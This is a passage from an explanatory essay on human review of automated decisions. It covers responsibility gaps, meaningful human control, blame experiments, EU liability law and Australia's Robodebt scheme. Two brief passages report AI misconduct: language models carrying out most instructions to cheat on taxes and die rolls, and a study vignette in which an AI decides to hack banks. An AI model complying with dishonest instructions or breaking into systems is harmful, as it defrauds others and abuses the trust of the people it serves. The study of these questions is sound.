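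According to Matthias, this stops working when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it.

Matthias dismissed human review in a footnote. For a system that diagnoses lung cancer, the "trivial solution" would be for an expert to verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility. But the system was intended for places without an expert, and if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machines. This objection doesn't apply directly to the benefits agency, which does have officials. But if the agency bought the system to save their time, it has a reason to give them less time for each flag.

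In another footnote, Matthias considered the suggestion that people can at least predict how often a machine will fail. He replied that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to answer the question of responsibility. Much of the later disagreement depends on whether he was right.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that the programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent, because a machine that chooses for itself may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander isn't responsible either, if the machine really picks its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be responsible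 themselves. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that armies would come under pressure to drop the requirement as battles became faster. A version of the problem remains even if a person has the last word. If a pilot shoots down an aircraft that a computer wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. An official who can't check a flag against other evidence is in a similar position. The rest of the argument applies less well to benefits decisions, since a model that scores claims doesn't choose its own aims, and the agency can test it on old cases before using it.

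Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish at least four responsibility gaps, and argue that a bureaucracy can have them even if its machines don't learn. The table applies them to the benefits agency and shows how much a reviewer might help.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the benefits agency | Would a reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | A payment stops by mistake and everyone involved has a good excuse | Yes, if she has the time and information to check |
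| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The official can't tell a colleague why she confirmed a flag | Yes, if she forms reasons of her own |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to the public | A private contractor keeps the workings of the software secret | Very little |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The manager looks only at how many flags the office has cleared | No, and she may make it worse |

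Having a reviewer may make the last gap worse because other people can leave the worrying to her. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people may defer too much to the machine while its designers rely too much on people for safety. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) sees a similar danger in armed forces, where commanders may use these systems as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgement. The European Commission had the same worry about employers in 1992.

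### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system that flags every large deposit may find many real overpayments and still fail to meet the tracking condition, because it would also flag a back payment that the claimant was entitled to.

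The relevant reasons include values. If the law requires the agency to spare families in hardship, hardship has to affect the outcome. But the software itself doesn't have to detect it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the condition applies to the people and the machine together, so an official who asks about the rent can account for hardship that the software misses.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

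Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. Suppose the provider's engineers know that the system misreads back payments, but think the agency is responsible for using it properly. The agency's manager accepts responsibility for stoppages, but has not been trained and so believes that the system almost never errs. Tracing fails here because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

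This person need not look at individual claims. A manager can satisfy tracing if she has studied the test results, chosen the threshold, and accepted that she must answer for wrongful stoppages. So can a designer who understands the system and accepts responsibility for how it affects claimants. An official who signs whatever appears on her screen does not satisfy tracing if she has no way of understanding the system, even if she expects people to blame her.

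An agency could therefore have meaningful human control without any reviewer, as long as the system also met the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a person can control a weapon without being near the attack in space or time, but they doubted that commanders could yet understand such weapons well enough.

Having meaningful control in their sense doesn't guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control of it, and an agency that deliberately chooses a cruel threshold has meaningful control of the system that applies it. Their account also doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant or how reliably the system must respond to them, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the benefits system meets them.

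### Does responsibility require a reviewer?

The argument for employing a reviewer so that someone is responsible has four premises:

1. When a decision seriously affects someone, some person should be morally responsible for it.
2. A person can be responsible for a decision only if she has enough control over it and knows enough about it.
3. If the system decides alone, nobody has enough control over the particular decision, or knows enough about it.
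4. A reviewer with time, information and authority does.

So an agency can have a responsible person for each serious decision only if it employs such a reviewer. To conclude that the agency should employ her, we must also assume that having a responsible person is worth any mistakes she adds. The argument doesn't justify employing a reviewer who signs without looking, because that reviewer doesn't meet the conditions in the second premise.

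Critics have mostly attacked the third premise, that nobody has enough control or knowledge when the system decides alone. Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander controls whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, as long as there was a real choice not to deploy it. The manager who switches on the benefits system has the same kind of control. Himmelreich sets knowledge aside, but the manager also has some knowledge if she knows the error rate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that someone who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for what it does. Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also rejects the gap because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies.

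A defender of the argument can return to Matthias's point about statistics. If the manager approves a system that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, she is responsible for a policy that will wrong roughly 100 people. But nobody has considered whether to stop this claimant's payment. If the claimant asks "Why me?", the manager can only describe the policy.

This reply makes the first premise more demanding, because it requires somebody to be responsible for each decision as well as for the policy. We don't always insist on that. When a statute denies a benefit to anyone with savings above a limit, the legislators are responsible for the rule, and few people would hold anyone else responsible for each refusal. A wrongful stoppage is different, because it breaks the rules the agency should apply. So the demand for a responsible person in each case is more convincing where the system may be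 wrong, or where the law leaves a value judgement open, than where the system applies a clear rule to undisputed facts.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist and asks when they would arise. If the manager deployed the system carelessly, or in order to hurt claimants, she is to blame however autonomous it is. A gap is plausible only if everyone took proper care, but in that case it is hard to say what anyone would have been to blame for if the machine had been an ordinary one. Königs adds that such gaps, if they occur, are not very worrying. Careless people would still be blameworthy and so would still have a reason to be careful, which counters the fear that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour.

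Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is partly about words, because if "gap" implies that something is wrong, Königs could say instead that an absence of blame is sometimes acceptable.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have pointed out that we accept a bridge collapse if everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it by themselves. If the benefits agency never agreed on how many wrongful stoppages were tolerable, it can't excuse the hundredth by saying it took due care.

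Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some responsibility gaps. When competing moral demands can't all be met, the choice is tragic, and leaving it to a machine can spare people a burden. This is a weak reason to automate benefits decisions, since the agency could often avoid the tragic choice by recovering the money in instalments.

### Organisations and appointed officials

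Someone might also reject the first premise because it requires a person to be responsible, when the agency itself could be. The agency chose the system, set the targets and holds the audit results, so it arguably has more control and knowledge than any of its staff. It can apologise and change its procedures even after everyone involved has left. Schulzke gives a related answer to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreading responsibility along the military chain of command.

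But an agency acts only through its staff, and if each of them can blame somebody else, none has much reason to take care. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that it is older than AI. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) notes that the term "responsibility gap" traditionally covers harm by collective agents as well as by machines. Making the agency responsible may therefore just move the gap. This shows only that particular people must be responsible for their own parts in the outcome. Those people could be the manager and whoever bought the software, so it doesn't follow that someone must review every flag.

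A job title doesn't give a person control or knowledge, which is the objection to filling a gap in responsibility by naming someone. Sparrow made this point about military commanders. If an army holds them responsible for machines they can't control, somebody will answer for the deaths, but the army risks a grave injustice to its own officers. An agency does something similar if it declares the official "responsible for all stoppages" but gives her four minutes to review each flag.

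The defender can agree, because the fourth premise is only about reviewers with time, information and authority. Appointing someone also makes some moral difference, because it gives her new duties and she may deserve blame if she neglects them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that social and legal roles help determine whom we can fairly hold responsible. But they warn that a system may not be under meaningful human control if commanders don't see its actions as their own, however strict the legal duty is.

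Kiener argues in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* that people can make themselves answerable for harm that AI causes simply by saying so, much as they can give permission, even after the event. Being answerable doesn't require deserving blame. A senior official who accepts responsibility in this way after a wrongful stoppage can give the claimant someone to question, even if nobody was at fault.

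### Three formal types of human involvement

How much control and knowledge a reviewer has depends partly on which questions the software sends her. Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop arrangements using computability theory, the study of what machines can compute. They describe the software as a machine that can pause to query an outside source, called an oracle. The reviewer is the oracle, although she may give wrong answers.

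They count the machine's *real* questions, which are those where different answers leave different sets of possible results. The option to stop the machine without any result doesn't count.

| Type | Real questions | Mathematical equivalent | Example in the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, so the person can only stop the process | A total function, whose result doesn't depend on the person | The official can let a stoppage through or block it |
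| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the final result | A many-one reduction | The official chooses between stopping the payment, recovering the money in instalments and doing nothing |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | A Turing reduction | The software asks whether a deposit was a one-off, recalculates, asks about children, and so on |

Under this classification, an official who must confirm every stoppage may be doing only trivial monitoring, although Baum and Laux would call her a gate. The label "trivial" is a little misleading here, because the mathematics treats a blocked stoppage as no result even though it matters to the claimant, who keeps her money.

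The boundary between the last two types is also less sharp in theory than in practice. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a designer could replace a fixed series of questions with a single choice from a long list. Twenty yes-or-no questions would become one choice among 2^20 (1,048,576) options, which a machine could handle but no official could.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because the official learns something about what the software is doing from each question, and so faces a chain of small black boxes instead of one big one. But they argue that this kind of interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. With the two simpler types, someone decides to use the system and someone decides what to do with its output, so a court can easily see what each person did. After forty exchanges between the official and the software, it may be impossible to tell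 which answer led to the mistake, even with a complete log. They call this trade-off between explaining the software technically and attributing legal responsibility unavoidable.

Their argument doesn't quite establish the trade-off, because the formal definitions include no measure of explainability or responsibility. The trade-off is still a plausible generalisation. The agency could also rerun the software with one answer changed to see whether the result changes. This won't always work, because a different answer may lead to new questions that nobody answered at the time.

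An official's act can be easy to link to a result without her deserving blame for it. If she can only confirm or block a decision to stop a claimant's payments, the log shows clearly that she confirmed it, but she may have known nothing about the claimant. If she has answered a dozen questions about the claimant's income and family, she knew more and had more influence, so blaming her may be fairer, even though her share in the decision is harder to measure. A court that looks only for the clearest link may therefore blame someone who had little chance of knowing the decision was wrong.

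## Who gets the blame and who pays

Newspapers and police chiefs often name a culprit long before any court does, and they tend to pick whoever was nearest the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

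### Three Mile Island

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, backup pumps started, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, all as designed. But the valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

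The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves.

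The operators did make things worse, so they deserved some of the criticism. Elish objects that most of it fell on them, although the managers and the control room's designers had at least as much influence over what happened.

The rules for approving a system can push blame the same way. In 2009, an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic after its speed sensors froze, the autopilot handed over control and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish explains that under US certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the failure could only be the pilots'. A benefits agency can shift blame in a similar way by calling its model advisory, because every wrongful stoppage then counts as the official's decision.

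Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The software had also plainly failed to do what it was designed to do. By contrast, a benefits model with a known error rate of 1% performs as specified even when it is wrong about a particular claimant.

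Elish picked famous accidents and studied how people talked about them, so her study cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments can test it more directly.

### When the person and the machine both err

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked people about cars that kill a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver meant to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In one version, the main driver stays on a fatal course and the second driver does nothing, much like an official who confirms a wrong flag.

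In the first study, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. A machine received 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a person did, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In a second study, the machine received 76 in a fully automated car and 60 when a person monitored it. These scores combine ratings of the car with ratings of the company that designed it, so the human monitor seems to have reduced the blame placed on the company too.

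The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first two studies, people rated the human driver about 17 points higher than the machine. The gap was about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and less than 3 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

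TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an experiment in which participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash. This is very close to what Elish describes.

By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers across different situations. The two results could both be true if people generally judge machines harshly but look for a person to blame when one shares control with the machine.

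*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in office work. In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about two-member teams processing bank loans. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a second person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They apparently did so because they saw the AI as having less freedom to choose, and the effect held even when they imagined being the human themselves. The researchers did not preregister the studies, so they could have adjusted their analysis after seeing the data, but the effect appeared in all four.

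This seems to conflict with the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, in which overseers with only one option felt less responsible. But those overseers had lost their discretion, while the loan processors presumably still had theirs. The drone overseers with one option also rated the system's developer no more responsible than other participants did, so some of the responsibility they no longer felt was not assigned to anyone.

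It is less clear whether a reviewer protects a public agency. Nyilasy and colleagues compared the two team members and did not ask about the bank, and Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that used the drone. In a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people, respondents did not hold public organisations to a lower standard for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. That suggests an agency cannot easily avoid blame by pointing to its software. It may be easier to shift blame to an official, because people tend to blame whoever carries out the harmful act, and at the benefits agency the official stops the payment. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either an AI or a person told the other to make money, and the other decided to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever of them did the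 hacking.

### The reviewer who disagrees

A reviewer who overrules a machine risks having its output used as evidence against her if the machine was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed.

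| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | about a third |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly three quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, which would explain why the error rate helped the radiologist. Jurors may also have reasonably concluded that if the AI could see the bleed, a careful doctor could have too.

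A reviewer who knows about this penalty has a selfish reason to defer to the machine, so what looks like automation bias may sometimes be self-protection. If she cancels a correct flag, an auditor can ask why she ignored the warning, but if she confirms a wrong one, she can at least say that the system made the same mistake.

Changing the order of work can reduce the penalty. In a follow-up, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, but only 53% did if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Benefits officials might therefore also be less afraid to disagree with a flag if they assess the claim before seeing it.

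Doctors who follow an AI's recommendation of a nonstandard treatment are probably less exposed to malpractice claims than many people assume, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. The article reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults that tested this scenario.

Algorithmic advice does not seem to shield judges from blame, however. In survey experiments, about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The defendant then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9% more if the judge had followed an algorithm's advice than if the judge had decided alone, and about 6% more if the judge had rejected its advice to imprison the defendant. In a further sample of about 1,400 people, neither difference was statistically significant. Some respondents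 seem to have thought that the judge who followed the advice had failed to judge the case independently.

These findings cast some doubt on Albright's suggestion that Kentucky's bail recommendation protected judges from blame, though judges may have believed that it did. Radiology may differ because a scan shows a bleed that is already there, whereas nobody can know what a defendant will do. A flag about last month's income is more like a scan because it concerns something that has already happened.

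### Moral distance

People may also behave worse when a machine carries out the act. Moral distance, the separation between a person and the harm she helps to cause, can make the harm easier to accept. A manager who would never tell a colleague to unfairly stop a family's benefits might be more comfortable setting a system to recover as much money as possible.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested something close to this. They had 597 people watch ten die rolls on a screen and report the results, and paid them one cent for a reported one, up to six cents for a six. Some participants reported for themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. The share who were honest depended on how they gave their instructions:

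| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results were similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Changing the labels on the dial, which might have suggested that seeking profit was acceptable, made little difference.

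The experiments show that people asked for more dishonesty when the controls were vague, but not that they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about moral emotions and found no clear interpretation of the answers. Participants may have felt less guilty, or just as guilty but happy to have the money.

Delegating to a machine rather than a person did not always make a difference. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. In a tax task, they asked machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%.

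The human agents, however, were much more likely to refuse, carrying out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models available at the time carried out roughly 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. This modestly supports keeping people in the process, because officials might refuse an order that a program would carry out. But the people in these experiments received the instructions and did the reporting themselves, whereas a reviewer may never see the system's instructions.

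Managers may also prefer to leave unpleasant decisions to software. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, found that 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany were more likely to delegate dismissals than promotions to an algorithm. If a company then has a junior employee confirm each dismissal, the manager gains some distance from the decision, and the employee may take the blame for it.

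### Fault

Even if the public blames an employee for harm, the organisation can be liable, meaning it has a legal duty to compensate whoever was harmed.

Under fault-based liability, the injured person generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A signature on the decision proves neither. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law, argues that what matters is whether the reviewer was really able to control the process and whether she used that ability. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) gives four conditions for effective control:

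- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene.

These four conditions are close to the ones philosophers set for moral responsibility. An official who has four minutes per flag and sees only a tax record probably fails the first, and perhaps the third. Silva Urdaneta treats a log of the official's actions as evidence of control, and so keeps it separate from the conditions.

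The claimant also has to show that the poor oversight caused his loss. Suppose a wrongful stoppage costs him 2,000 euros, and proper review would have caught 40% of such mistakes. If the court asks whether proper review would probably have prevented his loss, the answer is no, and he gets nothing. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, which compensates people for losing an opportunity to avoid harm, the court could award him 40% of the loss, or 800 euros. The doctrine therefore makes a big difference where even good reviewers miss most errors.

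If the official lacked control, liability does not automatically move to the agency or the software firm. On Silva Urdaneta's account, a court must find out who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions. A breach of the AI Act's oversight duties may help show carelessness, but it does not create liability by itself.

### The employer

Many legal systems also make an employer pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work. This helps the victim, because a bank can usually pay more than a loan officer. It also means a reviewer can expose her employer to liability as well as protect it. If she carelessly confirms the wrongful refusal of a loan, the applicant has a specific act to complain about.

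The rule works less well if the reviewer had no real chance to do better, because she may have done nothing wrongful for her employer to answer for. The victim then has to show that the organisation itself was careless, for instance in setting the four-minute target, and the evidence is in the organisation's own files.

In Spain, a private employer can in principle escape liability by proving that it took proper care to prevent the harm, while in France it generally cannot. Records of training and staffing could therefore help a Spanish bank more than a French one. Public bodies such as the benefits agency often fall under separate rules.

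### The product

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if nobody was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the directive makes evidence easier to obtain and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

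A reviewer's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If defective software misses a brain bleed and a careless radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. Under the directive, courts also consider foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, and one recital mentions lapses of concentration by people operating machinery. A patient could argue that automation bias is just as foreseeable.

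The directive offers little to the benefits claimant, however. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. Someone who loses a week's benefits because of defective software would normally have to prove fault or rely on the rules for public bodies.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. But the proposal left out cases in which the AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision, on the theory that such harm is no harder to trace than usual. Adding a reviewer could therefore have deprived the victim of the presumption. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no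 successor is planned.

### Paying to prove that oversight works

Contracts may fill some of the gap. In Bauer's model, a buyer cannot tell whether human backup is any good, because a skilled reviewer and a useless one look the same while the system works. A firm that supplies good reviewers could prove it by promising to pay a large sum if they fail, since firms with bad reviewers could not afford the same promise.

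Let *v* be the value of the job and *q* the probability that the buyer can prove a failure when one occurs. To make the buyer whole on average, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

*L* × *q* ≥ *v*, or *L* ≥ *v* / *q*.

If the job is worth 10,000 euros and the buyer can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise to pay at least 20,000. It also needs enough money or insurance to pay, and the courts must be willing to enforce a payment of twice the loss. If they enforce only ordinary compensation, a promise can be large enough only if the buyer can prove every failure.

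Proof becomes harder if the reviewer's tools run on the same AI model as the system she checks, because both may make the same mistakes. If shared errors reduce *q* from 0.8 to 0.6, the necessary payment rises from 1.25 to about 1.67 times the value of the job.

Since 2015, English courts have enforced payments above the actual loss if they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. Bauer argues that keeping skilled human backup could be such an interest, but that courts can recognise it only where good firms can already distinguish themselves. The market can therefore settle into a state where courts enforce large payments and good firms can distinguish themselves, or one where courts award only compensation for the actual loss and no firm can distinguish itself. If insurers withdraw for long enough, the market may fall into the second state and stay there after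 they return.

Bauer used the proof checker Lean to verify that the conclusions in the model's logical core follow from its assumptions. The proof does not show that courts behave as the model assumes, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The payment would go to the agency that hired the reviewers, so a claimant would benefit only indirectly, if the agency chose better reviewers.

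### Does a named reviewer make the organisation more careful?

People who favour naming a reviewer can say that it gives both her and her employer a reason to take care. She will check more thoroughly if she must answer for the result, and her employer will support her properly if it must pay for her mistakes. Critics reply that naming her mainly gives the employer someone to blame.

Both effects are possible, and which is stronger depends largely on how much a mistake costs the organisation. Suppose the benefits agency handles 10,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and quick reviews catch none of the errors. Longer reviews would cost 10 euros more per flag, or 100,000 euros in total, and prevent 50 wrongful stoppages. They would save the agency money only if each wrongful stoppage cost it more than 2,000 euros. If a stoppage costs the agency money only when the claimant complains, and one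 in four does, each complaint would have to cost it more than 8,000 euros.

Putting the official's name on the decision changes this calculation only if it changes what the agency pays. The agency may pay more if the name helps claimants identify a careless act for which it is liable. It may pay less if claimants or journalists treat the mistake as the official's alone. Elish warns that people may not use their legal rights if they think they are at fault themselves. The results from Nyilasy and colleagues make this plausible for reviewers, who may blame themselves when they should blame their working conditions.

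Soon after Uber's test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were disabled while that software was driving. Elish notes that the built-in brakes would probably have stopped the car in time. Awad and colleagues report that a county prosecutor nevertheless cleared Uber of criminal charges.

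The case for naming the reviewer is therefore strongest where her employer must pay for her mistakes and she has enough control to prevent them. If she has four minutes per flag and can lose her job for getting one wrong, the critics are right. An agency that wants to encourage care by naming someone could instead name the manager who sets the time limit, since the manager can change it.

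## Giving reasons and allowing challenge under the rule of law

A claimant whose payment has just stopped usually wants the agency to restart it, or at least explain why it won't, more than he wants damages or someone to blame. Under the rule of law, he can insist on this. The agency must have the legal power to stop the payment, and must itself exercise any discretion that power gives it. It must give him reasons and a hearing, and a court must be able to undo the result. An official who reviews the automated flag helps much more with some of these requirements than with others.

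Suppose the system again misreads a one-off back payment as monthly income, the official confirms the flag, and the claimant finds their bank account empty.

### The legal power

The agency first needs a statute that lets it stop payments on the grounds it uses. A reviewer adds very little here, because careful checking can't create a power the legislature never gave. A lawyer can find out whether the power exists before anyone switches the system on.

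Robodebt, the Australian scheme mentioned earlier, failed at this step. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a student earned 13,000 dollars in 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing, averaging would give her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight. She would seem to have hidden 500 dollars each time she claimed. But entitlement depended on actual earnings in each fortnight, so she owed nothing. The department asked people to explain such discrepancies. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years before, it could treat the average as their real income.

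A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. Senior officials knew of the problem and could have stopped the scheme or asked parliament to change the law. The proposal sent to ministers did not make the problem clear.

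Frontline staff had different information and much less power to change the scheme. Compliance officers had often asked employers for payslips before raising a debt, but the scheme shifted that work to recipients. Colleen Taylor, one of these officers, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 about the errors she was seeing, but the scheme continued. Better reviewers would have caught many wrong debts, but a debt based only on an average had no legal basis, even if the amount was right.

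Independent reviewers found the flaw fairly early. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefits decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the scheme carried on for everyone else. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. The scheme collapsed only after the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at 1.76 billion dollars or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

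### Who uses the discretion

If the statute says that the agency "may" stop a payment, somebody has to choose whether to stop it. In public law, the body to which the legislature gave a discretion must generally use it, and can't hand it to someone else without permission. English courts relax this rule for ministers, whose officials have been able to take decisions in the minister's name since the *Carltona* case of 1943. A public body may also adopt a policy about how it will usually decide, as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

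The benefits agency could therefore adopt a policy of stopping payments when the estimated probability of an overpayment exceeds 0.9. An official who can depart from the policy allows the agency to consider exceptions. If she treats the threshold as binding, the agency has given up part of its discretion, even though her name is on the decision.

A legislature can remove the need for a human official by authorising a computer to decide, as British benefits law does, or by replacing the official's discretion with a fixed rule. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or margin of assessment. A German agency could automate a refusal that follows directly from an income limit, but this section would not let it automate a choice between stopping a payment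 and recovering the money in instalments.

Requiring a human mind behind every decision can also hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich*, an Australian case from 2018, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him off some interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so he couldn't hold the tax office to it. The third judge dissented, arguing that the law had to take account of how agencies now make decisions. The dissent is more persuasive from the taxpayer's side, since he couldn't have known whether anyone had thought about his letter.

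In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case described in Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to credit scores that predict whether someone will repay. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighed her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

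The court wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and lenders generally don't know how the score works. The ruling puts the duties on the company that has that information.

A commentary published by Mondaq points out that the restriction doesn't apply if someone at the bank really decides whether to lend. That person must actually deliberate, not just pretend to. A loan officer who agrees with nearly every score could be doing either, so a court would have to look at what else she considered.

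### Officials who thought they had no choice

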